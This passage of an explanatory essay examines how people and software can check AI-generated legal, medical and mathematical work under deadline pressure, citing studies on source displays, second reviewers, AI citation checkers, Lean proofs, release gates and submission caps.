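Most of these designs take time, which a reviewer near a deadline lacks. A 30-second wait before each of 20 clinical notes would add ten minutes to a shift. In the study of 8,581 clinicians, AI scribes saved only about 16 minutes. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, answering first reduced over-reliance but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

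Hurried reviewers can also get around these designs. They can type anything into the box when they must answer first, read email when they must wait, or immediately click the button that reveals the advice. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had no queue of patients or clients, so their results may overstate how well these designs would work in a busy office.

Answering first is also hard with long documents, because a lawyer would have to write the whole brief. A narrower question might be practical. For example, the system could ask a doctor whether a patient's message describes anything urgent before showing the drafted reply. That would take a few seconds and direct attention to the kind of warning sign that physicians missed in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

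Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. If the 30-second wait applied to two of the 20 notes, it would add one minute a day. But the system would have to predict which two notes needed it, and as with confidence signals, errors in the other 18 would get no extra attention.

### Source passages beside claims

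Showing the source passage beside each claim can make a check faster. In the earlier example, checking 30 citations took four minutes each, or two hours. If the relevant passage were already on the screen and each check took one minute, the whole job would take half an hour. On the last evening, this could be the difference between missing the deadline and meeting it. (The one-minute figure is also invented.)

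*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) tested SymGen, which links parts of a generated text to the data behind them. With the links, people took an average of 1.98 minutes to judge whether a text was correct, about a fifth less than the 2.50 minutes they took without them. They also found the work easier.

Ordinary source links can instead slow people down. In the experiment on factual questions, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, but people took about 30 seconds longer on those questions. They clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of cases where links were available. Some said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, which is a poor reason to accept it. Adding an explanation alongside the links removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

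Linking claims more closely to the data behind them may help people judge each one. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot for analysing website visits. A user who hovers over "31.3% of users abandon their sessions" can see that the chatbot subtracted the 36% of selected visitors who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in their cart. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants who saw this display rated correct claims as more accurate than those who saw no explanation did. They also rated wrong claims as less accurate than those who saw computer code or no explanation did. Participants only rated claims, so the experiments do not show whether they would have stopped a faulty report.

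The passage also has to be the right one. In a study of eight people, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that participants often went back to keyword searches when the passages were inadequate or missing. One said evidence felt more trustworthy when its keywords matched the question and answer, but a passage can share every keyword with a claim and still contradict it.

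*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a design in which clicking a sentence in a patient summary opens the original note at the most similar sentence. The 46 clinicians who tested it on invented patient records gave it a high usability score, and one said it "saves a lot of time". The researchers did not measure time or errors caught. Hartman works for Abstractive Health, a company that sells such summaries.

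The software labeled a sentence "verified" if its similarity score was high enough. The label is risky because similar sentences can have opposite meanings. The scribe's error of turning "null demyelination" into "demyelination" might well have passed such a test. Clinicians would see the missing word if they clicked, but they might not click if they trusted the label.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real work by using the records of real heart-failure patients. Eight physicians answered questions about each patient, sometimes with an AI summary that listed its sources at the end. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and their accuracy was about the same. Physicians suggested showing each source when the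 reader hovers over a claim, to avoid scrolling to the bottom. The study still took place in a laboratory, with no patient waiting for a bed.

Showing reviewers more evidence does not always lead them to correct more. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA researchers edit AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. One interface showed the source passage when they clicked a citation. The other, also called PaperTrail, split the AI's answers into claims, matched them to evidence, and marked any that were unsupported. It also listed claims from the papers that the AI had left out, which a passage shown beside an existing claim cannot reveal.

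PaperTrail lowered the researchers' trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers still left about three quarters of the AI's text unchanged with either version. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning to use a cluttered screen in limited time may have taken attention away from editing. They measured how much people edited, not whether the edits were right, so a few well-chosen corrections would barely have changed the result.

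The researchers excluded data from another 12 people who completed the study, some of whom had spent less than ten minutes on each task and never used the evidence features. Excluding those people makes sense in a test of how the features work, but an employer would most need to reach reviewers like them.

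## Independent checks before release

Showing evidence beside a claim helps only reviewers who look at it, and some people in the PaperTrail study never did. An organisation can also add checks that work even if the first reviewer was in a hurry. It can give the draft to a second person, run software that looks up every citation, ask for a proof that a computer can check, or limit how much people may submit. These checks address different errors, and some are easier than others to skip when a deadline is close.

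### A second reviewer who trusts the first

Suppose two reviewers must sign every draft in a batch that contains 100 errors, and each catches 70% of the errors in whatever they check. The first reviewer misses 30. A second reviewer who works independently catches 21 of those, so nine go out. A second reviewer who trusts the first and checks only a fifth of the items before signing them all catches about four (0.2 × 0.7 × 30 = 4.2), so about 26 go out.

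The trusting reviewer does a fifth of the work and finds a fifth of the errors, so the time is not wasted. The danger is that everyone else believes only 9% of errors get through. The first reviewer may relax too. If having a colleague lowers each person's catch rate from 70% to 45%, about 30% of errors get through even when both check everything, the same share that one careful reviewer would miss.

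Two diligent people can also miss the same errors. Suppose a fifth of the errors can't be found by reading only the draft, and two reviewers who read only the draft each independently catch 87.5% of the rest. Each catches 70% of all errors, but together they still miss about 21%, and adding more such readers would barely help. If the second reviewer instead checked the sources and caught 90% of the errors the first one missed, only 3% would remain. The way the second reviewer checks therefore matters more than simply having a second reviewer, which fits Skitka's finding that pairs did no better than individuals.

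A second review usually comes last, so a deadline can easily remove it, as may have happened with the local counsel in Delaware.

### Software that looks up citations

Software can look up citations at any hour, including those a person might skip on the assumption that a senior colleague has already checked them. Liu and colleagues, the Princeton team that measured ChatGPT's citation errors, also built LePhantomCite, a test of AI citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what real cases had decided. AI agents then had up to 30 steps per excerpt to search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and list any errors.

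The table gives the share of each type of error that two of the agents caught. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, here running the model Opus 4.8.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation has a word or two changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
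| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 caught every invented case, but there were only about 30, so its true miss rate could be almost one in ten. The planted cases were also easy to spot because they cited series of law reports that do not exist. Chatbots usually invent more realistic cases, but looking one up will normally return either nothing or a case with a different name.

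GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all errors with searches and 58.2% without them, so a model that relies on memory is not much of an independent check on another model.

The agent also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as a volume number written as "216" instead of "276". A tool like this might have helped Sullivan & Cromwell, whose motion contained manual errors as well as fabrications.

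### What the false alarms cost

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a *recall* of 84.4%, the share of errors it flagged, and an *F1 score* of 55.0%. The F1 score combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that point to a real error:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These figures imply a precision of about 41%. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would raise about 207 flags, 84 of them right and 123 wrong. Checking them all at four minutes each would take nearly 14 hours, or about ten minutes per error found. This checking is well worth the time if a bad citation wastes 40 hours of other people's time.

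For every 100 errors, Claude Code would catch about 63 and raise only 20 false alarms. GPT-5 would catch 22 more but raise about 103 more false alarms, which adds around 20 minutes of unnecessary lookups per extra error caught. That extra time can be worthwhile for a court filing but may not be for an internal memo.

In real filings, a larger share of the flags would probably be false. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, which leaves roughly three correct citations for each bad one. If the excerpts used to test the agents had the same mix, GPT-5 raised about 40 false flags per 100 correct citations. On a 30-citation brief with two bad ones, it would then raise about 13 flags, 11 of them false. (This is only a rough estimate, partly because one citation can attract several flags.)

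Even so, following up 13 flags takes 52 minutes, while checking all 30 citations takes two hours. The lawyer would save more than an hour but miss about one bad citation in six. The greater risk is that a tired lawyer will dismiss the remaining flags unread after eight or nine false alarms in a row.

An agent can also run out of time. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating the same search. Liu and colleagues analysed a set of the errors it missed. In 37% of cases, it had hit the limit before verifying the citation, and in another 31% it had failed in other ways, such as finishing without checking every citation it had listed. The typical excerpt contained only two citations, while the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000. A report with no flags may therefore mean that the check never finished, so a useful tool would list the citations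 it did not check.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better on all of these measures.

### Real cases that do not support the point

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported earlier results in which GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers. They attributed this to free databases often leaving out the official page numbers, not to the model's ability.

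Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. The 14 model set-ups caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic, as a reviewer might when skimming.

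Telling the models to verify support on the cited page raised the share of wrong pages they caught in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also produced more false alarms. The same trade-off appeared between models. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of wrong pages but wrongly flagged 35% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and wrongly flagged 4%. Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim, since three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time.

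Models do better when they are given the whole opinion and are not asked to confirm a particular page. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The models had to classify each claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or neither. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a document with 30 such claims would have a 60% chance of at least one wrong verdict.

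The models were worse at detecting missing support than direct contradictions. They did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision never cited. A lawyer can therefore rely on software mainly to show that a case exists, and should use its verdict on whether the case helps the client only to decide which citations to read first.

### When one tool reassures another

Running one AI checker after another may catch fewer errors than a firm hopes, because an AI checker can rely too much on an earlier tool, just as a second human reviewer can rely too much on the first. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this by giving AI models notes from an analysis program and asking them to decide whether pieces of code had a security flaw. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, and others wrongly listed an existing check as missing.

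False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, because they removed the model's reason to search. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because they prompted the model to search for the check, which it found. The effect appeared in models from four companies, though its size varied.

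Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement did not recur on new code. Having the model verify each note in a separate step and then showing it the notes that turned out to be false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

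Liu and Gao tested single functions in two programming languages with false notes they had written themselves, so the figures may not carry over to legal briefs or medical notes. But the result suggests an easy precaution, giving the second checker the draft and the sources without saying that the first found nothing wrong. This might also help human reviewers such as Cranford, who trusted citations because a supervisor had added them.

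### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, someone writes out a statement and every step of its proof, and a program rejects the proof if any step does not follow, no matter how convincing the argument sounds or who wrote it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In this small case of verification debt, the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

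About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that failed did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. This alone is weak evidence that Lean would have helped, because the three failures came from one error and a manuscript picked at random had about a 55% chance of having no code. A better reason to think so is that when a wrong sign breaks an argument, the program will not accept one of the steps.

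Someone still has to confirm that the code proves what the paper says. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but would reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that left the statement true but weaker than the paper's theorem would be harder to notice, because the proof would pass.

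About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does, just as a reviewer might assume that a case supports an argument because the case is real.

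Comparing the statements can take a long time. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library. Running the check can also be difficult. The Xena post describes a request from Anthropic to look at 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

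Lean rejects invalid proof steps however rushed its users are, but time pressure can lead people to release work before the code is ready. According to the Xena post, OpenAI seems to have gone ahead while some of the code was incomplete. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also object to calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

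### Proofs about software

Computers can also check proofs about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The project also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input within stated limits. For example, some of the new proofs show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but these proofs do not cover larger inputs.

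A proof also covers only the property someone chose to prove. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Such faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. If an online shop applies every discount twice, nothing crashes, so a proof that its software cannot crash would not reveal the fault.

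Most of the material in the known incidents cannot be formally verified, because no one could state its claims precisely enough to prove them. For example, Lean cannot be used to prove that Kara Swisher made a remark, or that a patient's nausea is unrelated to pregnancy.

### Blocking release until a check is on record

These checks work only if someone runs them. An organisation can set up its systems to block release until the check is recorded, just as many software companies block code from being merged until it passes its tests. A docketing system that required a citation report could have stopped Judge Neals's staff from releasing an unreviewed draft.

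The record of a check has to be hard to produce without doing the check. Ticking a box marked "citations checked" can be as quick as the 1.2-second sign-offs at Cigna. If the record must include a link to each case in a legal database, with the relevant passage copied beside it, faking the record takes about as long as finding the cases and passages.

Liu and colleagues propose that courts screen documents automatically at or before filing. They cite AI tools that Stanford and Los Angeles County have introduced to look for defects in default judgments, which courts issue when one side does not respond. The software would flag possible problems, and court staff would still handle the filings.

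Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for the citations in their original briefs and could not find about 10% of them, mostly because those citations used the numbering of commercial databases. A court that automatically rejected every filing with a missing citation would turn away about 96% of accurate 30-citation briefs, assuming that the missing citations were scattered at random. AI agents also wrongly flagged correct citations that CourtListener lacked. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds.

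People without a lawyer would find it hardest to clear a false flag, because commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian court has said that a simple search there is enough to confirm that a case exists. But CanLII does not allow AI agents to search it, so a court could not simply connect a checker to it.

Any rule that blocks flagged output needs an exception for false alarms, and a lawyer ten minutes before a midnight filing deadline will use whatever exception the system offers. A court could avoid this by accepting the document on time and giving the lawyer two days to answer the flags, so the lawyer could meet the deadline and still do the check. A hospital could not do the same with an urgent message to a patient, who may act on it within the hour.

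### Limiting how much people submit

Requiring a check before release creates a queue if work arrives faster than people can check it. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv tried to reduce the inflow by limiting each submitter to two papers a month (reported in Retraction Watch's news roundup).

Monthly totals alone cannot show whether such a cap works. If submissions keep rising, they might have risen even more without the cap. A single month is also too short to separate the cap's effect from ordinary variation.

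How much a cap reduces submissions depends on how many papers each person sends. Suppose 40,000 papers arrive in a month, 30,000 from people who submit one each and 10,000 from 1,000 people who submit ten each. A limit of two per person would cut the total by 20%. If 38,000 people submit one paper each and 500 submit four each, the same limit would cut it by only 2.5%. Prolific authors could also get around the limit by asking their co-authors to submit for them.

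A cap on submissions does not check whether papers are sound. A paper full of invented references counts the same towards the limit as a sound one, and a careful researcher with three finished papers has to hold one back. The cap helps indirectly, because moderators with fewer papers can spend longer on each. They will catch more invented references only if they use the extra time to look some up.

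Unlike a second review, the cap still applies when people are in a hurry. An employer could set a similar cap based on how much its reviewers can check. If a reviewer has time to read 16 reports a day properly, the employer would accept 16 and leave the rest with the writers. It would also have to drop any target that rewards the writers for producing 32.
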